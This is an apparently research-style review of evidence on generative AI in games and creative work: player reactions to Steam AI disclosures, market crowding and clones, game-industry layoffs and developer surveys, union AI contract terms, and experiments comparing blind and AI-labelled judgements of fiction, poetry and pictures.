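Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, collected 508,192 English-language reviews and compared 5,970 games that carry the AI label with 5,186 that players had tagged "procedural generation". Games in the second group build their levels or worlds from rules written by a designer, as *No Man's Sky* does with its planets. Players recommended the AI-labeled games less often and wrote about them more negatively.

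The comparison is biased in favor of the procedural games. Players apply the "procedural generation" tag themselves, often to games they enjoy for that reason, while the AI label is compulsory. The AI games were also cheaper, more often free and more likely to be casual games, and their typical reviewer had played for 148 minutes, compared with 370 for the procedural games. Bazzaz and Cooper say that they compare how players perceive the two technologies and do not treat the technologies as equivalent.

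Bazzaz and Cooper also examined 600 reviews that mention AI. They drew 70% of the sample from reviews that did not recommend the game, because critics tend to give more specific reasons. The sample therefore shows what people object to, but it can't be used to estimate how many object. Players took generative AI as a sign that the developer had invested little in the game.

In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews of 89 games for AI-related words. The rate was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones. The 5-point difference has a margin of error from −3 to +13, so it could easily be zero. Only 19 games had no label, which makes their rate very uncertain. Counting reviews with at least one of the words gives a wider gap, 24.3% against 14.4%.

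Many complaints about games without the label contain AI words, partly because the word list includes "lazy", "soulless" and "copyright", which people used about games long before 2022. It also includes "AI", which in a game review often means the behaviour of computer-controlled enemies. Some players also mistakenly believe that a game was made with AI. VICE reports that *Shrine's Legacy*, a role-playing game released in October 2025, received negative reviews calling it "100% AI generated", which its developer denies.

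### What players say they would buy

Between June 25 and July 2, 2026, the data firm GameDiscoverCo surveyed about 3,800 Steam users on how they felt about buying games with an AI disclosure. WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games* gives the exact breakdown of their answers.

| Attitude to buying a game with an AI label | Share |
|---|---|
| Completely satisfied | 19.6% |
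| No problem with it | 23.4% |
| Neutral | 25.6% |
| Not too pleased | 23.3% |
| Would not buy | 8.1% |

If everyone in the bottom two rows refused to buy, AI games would lose 31% of their customers, well short of Game Oracle's 53%. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because people who are "not too pleased" will sometimes buy anyway, and the respondents were committed fans recruited through giveaways, who probably pay more attention to the label than less engaged buyers do. So either something else, such as budgets or weaker art, explains much of the gap, or the first lost sales lead to more. That could happen because Steam promotes games that people buy and play, so a game that loses a tenth of its early buyers can lose more than a tenth of its later ones.

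Carless's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* reports the survey's other results. About 44% of respondents said they read the disclosures in detail, and 45% said they glance at them. Only 17% believed that developers fully disclose AI art and sound. Players were most comfortable with AI use in code, which they named as acceptable about twice as often as placeholder art. Yet 56% wanted developers to disclose AI coding tools, which Valve had exempted from disclosure six months earlier.

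### Hits that used AI

Several successful games have used generative AI. PC Gamer mentions *The Finals*, a free-to-play shooter, and *Crimson Desert*, which has sold millions of copies in 2026. *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* won many awards in 2025 despite using AI-generated placeholders. *Valve softens Steam AI disclosure* (McGlynn, 2026) reports that the Indie Game Awards withdrew the game's prizes over this. *Arc Raiders* uses text-to-speech for its characters' lines, and PCGamesN takes its success as a sign that players have begun to accept some uses of AI.

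These games show that a game can use AI and still succeed, and Game Oracle never claimed otherwise. They don't show how AI affected their sales, because nobody knows how many copies *Crimson Desert* would have sold without it. Game Oracle's sample also covers only paid games, which excludes *The Finals*. *Clair Obscur*, *Crimson Desert* and *Arc Raiders* reportedly used AI for placeholders or voice lines, whereas most labelled games use it for images, which buyers see first. *The Finals* is an exception, since Game Oracle counts it among games that used AI extensively.

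### Whether AI games take sales from others

Revenue on Steam is concentrated in a small share of games. fragwyz estimates that the top 1% of games released between mid-2023 and mid-2026 took about 94% of the revenue, and the ten biggest took 62%. The median game with at least one review earned around $300. These estimates assume 30 sales per review at full price, so they are only good for rough comparisons.

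GamesRadar+ concludes that low-effort AI games take little attention or revenue from notable releases. It cites Alinea Analytics figures showing that 83% of the 11,127 games, demos and add-ons launched in one month never had more than 10 people playing at once.

Judging by review counts, fragwyz estimates that AI games as a whole had 3% to 6% of sales in 2024 and 10% to 27% from late 2025, compared with about a third of releases. But two hits often bring in 45% to 79% of a quarter's AI revenue. If AI games earned 20% of all revenue in a quarter, and two hits earned 60% of that, the other AI games together would have 8%. The hits are mostly large productions that would have come out anyway, so their revenue is weak evidence about competition from cheap AI games.

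Small developers hoping to sell a few thousand copies are most at risk, and they need players to come across their games. The best evidence that AI games make this harder comes from Next Fest, a Steam event where developers offer free demos. 薯泥 (2026) reports in *Valve承認Steam AI垃圾遊戲氾濫但解方還在想 暫不限制開發者上架* that more than 7,000 demos took part in October 2026. Valve shows the demos at random for the first two days so that nobody can manipulate the recommendations, and one of its staff admitted that this gives some low-quality games exposure. If, for example, 2,800 of 7,000 demos were cheap AI games that would not otherwise exist, the other 4,200 would get 40% fewer random showings than they would without them.

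Dilution is clearer on itch.io, a smaller site where anyone can publish a game. The site said on November 1 that developers were creating about 6,000 game pages a day, up from about 3,000 two months earlier, but that downloads and purchases had not doubled. It did not name AI as the cause, though 松本 notes that many users assumed in their comments that it was.

AI games also delay other developers. *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* (Dent, 2026) reports that a flood of new titles, many made with AI, had created a backlog of approvals. *Valve Forces Steam Devs To Play Their Own Games* (Harper, 2026) reports that Valve responded by requiring someone to run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it for review. Such a low bar suggests that many developers had been submitting games nobody had opened.

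No study seems to have tested whether AI-made games reduce sales of human-made ones. A difference-in-differences design could compare genres where AI-made games are common with genres where they are rare. Hits would make that comparison difficult, because a single hit such as *Arc Raiders* can double its genre's revenue in a quarter.

### Clones and sameness

The clearest threat to a small developer's sales is a copy of her own game. At a Valve event in South Korea in October 2026, developers asked about emails that used the threat of AI-made clones to extort money. Output Lag's *Valve won't ban AI-made games* (2026) lists three games involved, one of which faced a demand for $200 in Steam items. The makers of *Spookitchen*, a Korean cooking game, had withdrawn their demo because they feared clones. Copiers can work from a demo, so a clone can appear before the original is finished.

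PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem* quotes the company as not wanting to be "gatekeepers" of developers' tools. Valve advised developers to keep improving their games and stay close to their players. It also pointed out that imitations are much older than AI, but copying a popular game used to take months of work, which gave the original time to sell.

Clones are examples of sameness, but counting them would not measure the variety of the whole catalogue, on which there is very little direct evidence. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI games differ from one another, or compared that with the differences among games made without AI.

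In Bazzaz and Cooper's data, casual games make up about 31% of labelled games and 18% of the whole catalogue, excluding games in the "other" category. This is a small hint of crowding into one genre, which could make Steam's new releases more alike. But two casual games can be very different, and the genre was already popular with solo developers on small budgets.

Madanamootoo and Alla come closest to measuring whether AI narrows the range of games. Gamers Home's software turns a developer's brief into a production plan, which lists tasks and the skills they need, in about five minutes and for less than 60 cents. In fourteen months of these plans, they found "homogenization clusters", which they say may indicate that the range of games is narrowing. They list creative diversity as "not demonstrated" and call it the decisive open question, even though they have an interest in a favorable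 answer.

Similar plans don't necessarily lead to similar games. Two developers can follow nearly identical task lists, with art first and menus last, and make a horror game and a farming game. The plans also all come from one company's software, with no human-written plans for comparison, so some of the clustering may just be how production plans look. A better test would use the screenshots and descriptions on every Steam page to measure how much new games differ within each genre, and compare labelled games with unlabelled ones. Two-thirds of labelled games use AI for images and fewer than one in a hundred use it for level design, so any sameness would probably show up first in how the games look.

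## Jobs in game studios and screen production

Steam's disclosures show which games contain AI material, but not whether studios employed fewer people to make them. Game companies have cut about 55,000 jobs since the start of 2022. The evidence directly links AI to only a small share of those cuts, though many workers partly blame it. AI's effect on hiring, contract work and investment could be larger, but layoff counts don't include it.

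### Layoffs beside record sales

| Year | Jobs cut in the games industry |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about 8,500 |
| 2023 | about 10,500 |
| 2024 | about 15,650 |
| 2025 | about 9,200 |
| 2026, to early November | 10,977 |

The 2026 figure comes from the layoff tracker ASGC, as reported in 3DM's *2026年全球游戏行业裁员岗位达10977个 已超过2025年全年* (2026). ASGC forecasts about 13,000 cuts for the whole year, in line with the pace so far.

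Sales grew over the same period. The research firm Newzoo published successive estimates of worldwide spending on games in 2025 that ranged from $189 billion to $197 billion, and either figure would be a record. A game's success doesn't protect its developers from layoffs. According to 3DM, PlayStation recently cut developers who had worked on the hit *Ghost of Yōtei*. Shanklin (2026) writes in *Ubisoft lays off 166 more workers, opens a generative AI studio* that even developers at Rockstar fear layoffs while its *Grand Theft Auto VI* takes in billions of dollars.

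Rising sales with fewer workers could result from automation, or from companies cutting back after hiring too many people during a boom, as game companies did after the pandemic. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so it can't explain that year's 8,500 cuts. Layoffs fell by about 41% in 2025, while AI tools were improving quickly. The rise in 2026 fits an AI explanation better, but 3DM attributes the continuing cuts to large budgets, rising development costs and reorganisations.

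These totals also leave out hiring. A studio that cuts 100 artists and hires 100 programmers adds 100 to the total, while one that stops hiring artists adds nothing.

### What the developer surveys can show

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a large trade event, regularly surveys people who work in games. The share who said generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry rose from 18% in the 2024 report to 30% in 2025, 52% in January 2026 and 55% in the newest report, published in November 2026.

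| Report | Negative | Mixed | Positive | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30% | 51% | 13% | 6% |
| January 2026 | 52% | 30% | 7% | 11% |
| November 2026 | 55% | 35% | 8% | 2% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The largest change came when GDC redesigned the survey. The new platform gave people different questions depending on their job, location and employment, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views*. GDC warns in its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) that these changes make comparisons with earlier years difficult, but it prints the comparison for this question anyway. The redesign also brought in more investors, marketers and support staff. Executives and business staff are the groups most favourable to AI, so including more of them should have made the results less negative, and the turn against AI among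 developers was probably real.

The further rise from 52% to 55% probably doesn't reflect a real change in opinion. A larger share of respondents chose one of the three answers in November, and among those who chose one, 58% were negative in January and 56% in November.

In GDC's figures, business professionals use AI the most, at 58%, compared with 30% of people at game studios. Business operations staff are among the most likely to call AI's impact positive. These figures don't support GDC's suggestion that the more game workers know about AI, the less they like it.

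An opinion survey can establish how workers feel about a technology, but an answer of "negative impact" can reflect many complaints besides lost jobs. An artist who objects to how companies collected training data would give the same answer as one who lost her job to a model. In the November survey, respondents' main worries were copyright, replacement of people and the loss of their own skills, according to IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026). Workers who use AI don't necessarily approve of it. One senior artist in Ukraine told GDC, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

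The survey is also an unreliable measure of how many people have lost their jobs. 林 (2026), in *遊戲開發者大會報告：三分之一從業人員遭裁 AI 應用衝擊勞動市場*, reports that 34% of more than 2,600 respondents had been laid off in the previous two years, up from 28% in January. Parzl (2026), in *Entlassungswelle*, notes that the sample is not representative and that the organisers think people affected by layoffs were more likely to take part.

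The survey could greatly overstate layoffs if workers who lost their jobs were more likely to answer. For example, if 20 of every 100 workers were laid off and they were twice as likely as the others to answer, the survey would find that 33% had lost their jobs. A comparison with the tracker also suggests a large error. The tracker recorded about 20,000 cuts from the start of 2025 to early November 2026. If those were 34% of the workforce, the whole industry would employ only about 60,000 people, yet Ubisoft alone had roughly 20,000 in 2022. Either the tracker misses most layoffs, the survey greatly overstates them, or both.

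The share of respondents whose employer had made layoffs in the past year barely changed, from 50% in January to 49% in November. So the rise in respondents' own layoffs means either that the same companies made deeper cuts or that more laid-off people answered. Takahashi (2026), in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*, reports that GDC had recruited 12% more respondents, from 69 countries, to get a more global picture, which could also have affected the results.

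The evidence that laid-off people have difficulty finding another job is stronger, because it compares them with one another. In January, 48% had not found new work, and in November, 54% had not. GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years* reports that more than 80% of developers are concerned about their future in games, but this figure measures expectations rather than job losses.

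### The reasons companies give

The January survey asked people affected by layoffs which reasons their company had given, and let them choose up to three.

| Reason given by the company | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Restructuring | 43% |
| Budget cuts | 38% |
| Market conditions | 38% |
| Cancelled project | 32% |
| Change of strategic direction | 31% |
| Completed project | 8% |
| Automation or AI | 6% |

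If the same share applied to the 9,200 jobs lost in 2025, AI would have been a stated reason for about 550 of them. It may not have been the main reason for those losses, since most people named more than one reason.

The reasons companies give for layoffs can hide AI's part in them. A publisher that closes its copywriting team because a model now writes the copy could truthfully call that restructuring without mentioning AI. It would have a motive to do so, since many players and most of its own staff dislike AI. AI can also lead to job losses less visibly, by drawing investment away from games. A programmer in India told GDC that money was tight because investors wanted quick returns to put into generative AI. A studio that closes for lack of funding would report budget cuts, even if the funding had gone to an AI company.

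Layoffs can also be wrongly attributed to AI. An executive whose expensive game has failed may prefer to tell shareholders that AI has made the company more efficient, and workers may blame a new tool for a decision that managers had already made. GDC received more than 1,200 written answers on the causes of layoffs. Respondents mentioned AI adoption alongside mismanagement, greed, unrealistic expectations and tariffs, but GDC didn't report how many people mentioned each.

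Game studios seem more likely to understate AI's role in layoffs than to overstate it, because a studio that names AI as a cause can lose customers. But even if companies admitted AI's role in only one case out of four, AI would have contributed to 24% of the layoffs in the survey, still well under half. The 6% figure also describes 2025. The survey closed on December 5 of that year, and AI tools have improved a lot since.

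### Ubisoft, King and Krafton

It is hard to tell whether AI caused a company's job cuts, even when the company cuts jobs and invests in AI in the same week, as Ubisoft did. Shanklin reported on November 19, 2026, that the French publisher of *Assassin's Creed* was laying off 166 more people and opening a generative AI studio. Kerr (2026) writes in *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain* that the new subsidiary is meant to deliver "gameplay innovation" and support the publisher's workforce. Ubisoft's staff has shrunk by 5,200 in four years.

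Most of that reduction came before Motherbrain existed, and the latest 166 jobs equal about 3% of it. Ubisoft also had other troubles, and in January 2026 it cancelled six games, including a remake of *Prince of Persia: The Sands of Time*, and closed studios in Halifax and Stockholm. The subsidiary could have more effect on future hiring. If its tools do work that Ubisoft would otherwise have rehired people to do, those jobs will not come back, even if there are no further layoffs.

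The clearest allegation of direct replacement concerns King, the Microsoft-owned maker of *Candy Crush*. In July 2025, when King was cutting about 200 jobs, unnamed employees told the trade site MobileGamer.biz that AI tools would replace the level designers and copywriters who had helped build them. People who built the tools would know what they could do, but were less well placed to know why managers had chosen their teams. Microsoft was also cutting thousands of jobs across the company at the time.

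Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG*, was more open. After declaring itself an "AI first" company in October 2025, it froze hiring except for teams working on original games and AI, and offered staff money to resign. The company presented the offer as support for employees who wanted to choose their own direction as AI changed their work. Its profits were high at the time, so financial distress does not explain the freeze. Layoff counts may not include hiring freezes or voluntary departures.

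Other plans are still only targets. The Japanese publisher Square Enix said in November 2025 that it wanted generative AI to handle 70% of its testing and debugging by the end of 2027. How many testers will lose their jobs can't be known for certain from the share of tasks automated, since a studio could use the time saved to test more thoroughly.

### Concept artists, translators and beginners

Concept artists draw the characters and places that a team then builds in detail. In the November survey, 40% of respondents used generative AI at work, and IT之家 reports that 22% of those users, or about 9% of all respondents, made concept art or visual ideas with it. This share is small, but a designer who generates 30 sketches in an afternoon may no longer ask an artist for any. The survey does not separate such designers from artists who use AI to speed up their own work.

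An early report from China suggests a much larger effect. In April 2023, Rest of World quoted one recruiter in Hangzhou, who estimated that illustrator jobs in games had fallen by about 70% in a year. He also blamed regulation and a slowing economy. The Chinese government had stopped approving new games for eight months, until April 2022, so studios had other reasons to commission less art.

Job losses among translators are harder to track because game companies often hire them through outside agencies. When the work stops, these translators get no more orders instead of being laid off. The fall in translation posts on freelance platforms and the AI translations declared on Steam are therefore better evidence than layoff figures, though neither shows how many game translators have lost income.

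Staff writers have lost jobs at a high rate, but the cause is uncertain. GDC (2025) found that 19% of people in narrative roles had lost their jobs in the previous year, compared with 11% of all developers. Language models are good at writing the short lines that background characters speak. In 2023, Ubisoft introduced a tool for drafting such lines and said its writers would select and edit the results. But studios that cancel games also need fewer writers, and cancelled projects were a far more common explanation for layoffs than AI.

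AI could remove some of the routine work through which people enter the games industry. Quality assurance (testing games for faults) is among the most common jobs for people under 35, and 76% of those in the field have less than ten years' experience. In the November survey, 76% of respondents in quality assurance and community support called AI's impact negative, the highest share that IT之家 reports.

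In January, 74% of the roughly 50 students in a GDC survey said they were worried about their job prospects. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The students mentioned AI displacement, AI screening of their applications, a shortage of entry-level posts and competition from experienced people who had lost their jobs. The last of these would exist without AI. GDC also surveyed 105 educators, and 87% expected the industry climate to hurt their students' chances or had already seen it do so, but that question was about the economy and the industry in general. Neither result measures how many entry-level jobs AI has removed.

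### Union rules on replicas and scripts

Actors and writers in the United States have gone further than game developers in putting limits on AI into contracts. Their unions, SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America, made AI a central issue in their 2023 strikes.

The film and television contract that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in December 2023 covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio needs the actor's consent and must give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If the actor takes part in making the replica and the studio uses it for a scene that would have taken her three days to film, the studio owes her three days' pay. For a replica made from existing footage, she negotiates a fee. Studios may not count replicas of background actors toward the minimum number of human extras they must hire.

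The payment rule removes much of the saving on the actor's wages, but it doesn't protect the make-up artists, camera operators and lighting crew who would also have worked those three days. The 2024 contract of their union, IATSE, gives them weaker protection by barring employers from requiring workers to write AI prompts in a way that displaces other employees covered by the contract.

With a wholly invented character, there is nobody to ask for consent. The 2023 contract does not ban studios from using such a "synthetic performer" in place of a human actor, but it requires them to notify SAG-AFTRA and give the union a chance to bargain.

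The Writers Guild's 2023 contract prevents studios from generating a poor script with AI and paying a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Under the contract, AI output doesn't count as literary or source material, so the person who turns it into a screenplay receives the pay and credit due to its first writer. Companies must tell writers when material they give them contains AI text, and they can't require writers to use AI. Writers may use it with the company's consent.

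The Writers Guild's three-year contract expired on May 1, 2026, and SAG-AFTRA's on June 30, so the terms now in force may differ.

Game performers had to strike to get their own terms from major game companies. They stopped work in July 2024, suspended the strike in June 2025 and ratified a contract that July. The contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike, when a studio could otherwise keep generating their lines.

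In May 2025 Epic Games put an AI version of Darth Vader into *Fortnite*, using a voice based on James Earl Jones's with his family's approval. SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint, arguing that the company had replaced its members' work without first bargaining over it. Other actors had voiced Vader in games for years, so the replica could take work from them even though Jones had agreed to the use of his voice.

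These rules apply only to companies that sign the contracts. They do not cover a studio that uses non-union actors or generates a whole film without actors.

### AI video and work for film crews

The most quoted figure for job losses in American entertainment is a forecast from a January 2024 study by the consultancy CVL Economics, which projected that AI would affect nearly 204,000 positions over three years. CVL surveyed 300 executives, and three quarters said that AI had already helped their companies remove, reduce or merge jobs. Artists' groups, including the Animation Guild, commissioned the study. An affected position may change without disappearing, so the figure does not mean that 204,000 people will be out of work.

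Filming in the Los Angeles area fell before video generators were good enough to replace much of it. FilmLA, which handles filming permits there, counted 23,480 shoot days in 2024, 5.6% fewer than in 2023, when strikes had stopped production for months. OpenAI did not release its video generator Sora to the public until December 2024. Streaming companies were ordering fewer shows, and other places offered producers generous tax breaks. AI could account for more of a later fall in filming, but its effect would need to be separated from these trends.

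Productions now use AI for individual shots. Netflix said in July 2025 that it had used AI to generate a collapsing building for the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than its usual effects methods would have allowed, and that the series could not have afforded the shot otherwise. If so, no effects artist lost work on that shot. But Netflix has an interest in saying this, and the same tool would also be cheaper for shots that it used to pay effects artists to make.

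The video-editing company Kapwing examined the 15,000 most popular YouTube channels in late 2025 and found that 278, or about 2%, contained nothing but low-quality AI video. Together, those channels had 63 billion views. On a new account, 104 of the first 500 short videos that YouTube showed were also low-quality AI video. These counts depend on Kapwing's judgement of what is low quality. They also cannot be used to estimate job losses, because much of this material, such as clips of talking animals, does not replace anything a professional crew would have filmed.

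Short dramas are a more direct source of competition. These serials are made for phones, with episodes of a minute or two. American ones often cost less than $300,000 and take about a week to film. A generated version could therefore replace the whole shoot, including the actors, rather than a single effect. SAG-AFTRA introduced a contract for low-budget serials of this type in October 2025, but it protects only the performers a producer hires.

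Counts of shoot days would show whether crews are losing work, and hours spent watching filmed dramas would show whether those dramas are losing their audience. The number of AI short dramas is weak evidence of how much work they displace, just as the number of AI songs on Deezer is weak evidence of what musicians earn.

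## How people judge AI work when they do and do not know its origin

How much people like an AI novel, song or short drama may depend on who they think made it. In a blind comparison, people judge human and AI work without knowing which is which, so the result depends on the work itself. In a label experiment, everyone sees the same work, but researchers tell some people that a person made it and others that AI did, so any difference in ratings comes from the label. People often choose AI work in blind comparisons, but they tend to rate the same work lower when it is labeled as AI-made.

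### Blind comparisons of fiction

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the 50 authors.

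Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage and chose the better-written one. In separate comparisons, they chose the passage closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own passages, and the lay readers were 516 college-educated people.

| Share of comparisons won by AI | Model given samples only | Model trained on the author's books |
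|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Lay readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| Lay readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The first column is calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make preferences look stronger than they are. Experts chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the untrained AI passage. The paper describes this as a preference by a factor of six to eight because its ratio divides the odds of choosing AI by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the preference.

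Training on an author's books raised AI's share of quality wins by a median of 13 points per author. Experts slightly preferred the trained models (uncertainty range about 52% to 64%), and this result rests on only 30 AI passages, one per author. Lay readers had a clearer preference on average, but they hardly agreed with one another about which passage in a pair was better.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the extra training and AI writing in 62% afterwards. This seems to be the same experiment with fewer lay judges, so it is not independent confirmation. The percentages are probably higher because each pair is counted by the majority vote of its three expert judges, which would turn 73% into about 83% and 58% into 62%.

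Readers' written explanations of their choices suggest why the two groups differed. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Experts also disliked clichés, which were common in the untrained models' passages and much rarer after training.

### Poems and pictures

People already preferred AI poetry in blind tests when models were much weaker. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested poems that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the styles of famous poets. In their first experiment, 1,634 people judged ten poems each and did slightly worse than chance at telling whether a human or an AI had written them. In the second, 230 people who were told nothing about the authors rated the AI poems 5.30 out of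 7 for quality on average and the human poems 4.18.

The human poets in the second experiment were Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Dorothea Lasky. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts liked the AI poems because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. Someone reading Chaucer without notes, for example, may well give him a low score. The computer scientist Davis (2024) judged the AI poems harshly in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. The experiment measured which poems the public enjoyed more on a first reading, so its results are compatible with his view that the AI poems were bad.

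The largest picture test was an online quiz that the blogger Scott Alexander ran in 2024. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people who judged whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The typical participant got 60% right, a little better than listeners did with randomly paired songs. AI had made 26 of the pictures (52%) and about 56% of participants' favourites, so participants liked the AI pictures about as much as the human ones, or slightly more.

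### Limits of the blind tests

A 450-word passage can show whether a model writes good sentences, but not whether it can sustain a plot for 300 pages. The fiction test also supplied the content of each passage, so writers and models didn't have to invent much. Imitating an author favours a model trained on that author's complete works over a person with 20 samples. The writers might have done better with their own stories.

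Whole books containing AI text have done worse. In the study of ebook sales by Chakrabarty and colleagues, novels with substantial AI text earned about half as much as novels with none, although buyers were not told whether either kind contained AI text. The AI text may not explain the whole gap, because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. A skilled author who edits AI drafts might do better. Generating the text of a novel with the style-trained models from the fiction test cost a median of $81, compared with the $25,000 that the human writers would have earned, but the $81 covers only raw text.

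The choice of works also affects the results. The AI images in the picture test came from people who make AI art, and Alexander removed any with obvious faults such as garbled text or malformed hands. The test therefore used good AI pictures, whereas most of the AI pictures on the stock image marketplace never sold. The fiction test is fairer in this respect because each trained model produced only one passage per author.

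All these tests used models that are now several generations old. The experts' preference for human writing over untrained AI is probably the result most likely to have changed. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT Image 1.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on work such as adverts, product videos and web pages. The judges were 28 professionals from Contra, a network of independent creative workers. But every work was AI-made, so the benchmark can't show how the models compare with professionals.

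Professional judges agreed more on whether a model had followed its instructions than on how good the result looked. For web pages, their agreement fell from 0.48 at the ideas stage to 0.33 at the final stage, on a scale from 0 to 1. By then all four models were producing working pages, and the judges increasingly chose by personal taste. As models improve, the winner of a blind comparison may depend more on who is judging.

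### How much an AI label lowers ratings

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on ratings. The researchers changed their conclusion after running 16 larger experiments between March 2023 and June 2024. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which covers 27,491 participants, reports consistently lower ratings for creative writing with an AI label. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

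In most of these experiments, everyone read text by ChatGPT, which the researchers attributed either to AI or to a participant in an earlier study. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes attempts to shrink the penalty for the AI label. Having people read about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities first made no difference, and neither did asking them to judge coherence instead of artistry. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment but not in the next. Giving the AI a name and a face increased the penalty in one experiment but not in two repeats of it.

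The penalty also applied to excellent human writing. In one experiment, 1,572 people read winning stories from a short story competition. Ratings fell by 0.393 points when the researchers attributed a story to AI, and by nearly as much (0.390) when they attributed it to a person using AI. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that disclosing AI assistance lowered ratings, especially when AI had generated new content.

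Raj and colleagues think readers find AI writing less authentic. In every experiment that measured authenticity, adjusting for it made the penalty statistically insignificant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who dislike a story for any reason may also rate it as less authentic.

Perceived effort is another possible reason. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave each of 254 people one of two AI-written stories of about 200 words. Readers who thought a person wrote the story typically guessed it took 148 minutes, while readers who thought AI wrote it typically guessed 6 minutes. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more.

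Yet the AI label did not significantly lower ratings, which averaged 4.52 with the AI label and 4.72 with the human one. The study is too small to contradict the 6.2% penalty found by Raj and colleagues. Its uncertainty range runs from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a bonus of about 0.2, which easily includes a penalty of that size. Readers' attitudes toward AI mattered more. Those who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had an AI label, while those who liked AI showed little or no such difference. About 14% of the original participants couldn't correctly recall the author information, though it had appeared just above the story, so a small notice on a shop page might have less effect than a label in an experiment.

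### Whether people pay less for AI work

A lower rating costs a creator money only if it changes what people buy. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether an AI label changes what people will pay. They had 654 Americans read part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had offered at least that much had to pay it, so participants had no reason to give a false answer.

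The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. It had no statistically significant effect on the money people offered (down 1.1%), the amount of work they offered (down 1.7%) or their reading time (down around 2%). Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even in this group, people who had seen the AI label offered about as much as those who hadn't.

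This experiment is the best evidence that an AI label may lower ratings without lowering what people will pay, but it can't rule out a modest loss of sales. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. If the label's effect on ratings changed offers at the same rate, they would fall by about 1.3 cents, or 8%, which is probably too little for an experiment of this size to detect. Participants also made their offers halfway through the story, when they already wanted to know the ending, whereas someone who dislikes AI might never start a book with an AI label. Raj and colleagues also found no effect when people could give up 10 cents to read another sample, but in that experiment the label hadn't significantly lowered the story's appeal either.

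Evidence of a price premium for human-made work comes mostly from what people say they would do. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but Abel and Johnson's results are a good reason to doubt such answers. Market data are inconclusive. Human-written ebooks cost about twice as much as AI ones on Amazon, but buyers aren't told which are which, and the lower review counts of AI-labelled games on Steam may have other causes.

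### When people guess who made a work

People can prefer AI work and still dislike the AI label, as Porter and Machery's poetry study shows. According to Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, people who didn't know who wrote the poems rated the AI ones 1.12 points higher than the human ones. Attributing a poem to a named poet instead of AI raised its rating by 0.81 points. If the two effects add up, accurately labelled AI poems would still beat accurately labelled human poems by about 0.3 points. But if people only slightly preferred an AI work without labels, accurate labels would lead them to rate the human work higher. The 0.81 points may also overstate the value of human authorship, because they include the effect of the fame of poets such as Shakespeare.

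When work has no label, people form their own beliefs about its origin, and they are more likely to think a person made it if they like it. In the picture test, 77% of participants thought a person had made their favourite picture, while 55% of the other participants thought so about the same pictures. The gap was about the same for AI-made and human-made favourites. It also appeared among people who disliked AI art.

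| Opinion of AI art | Most negative | Most positive |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite picture was AI-made | 47% | 60% |
| Of those, thought a person had made it | 80% | 56% |
| Favourite was AI-made and they thought a person had made it | 37% | 34% |

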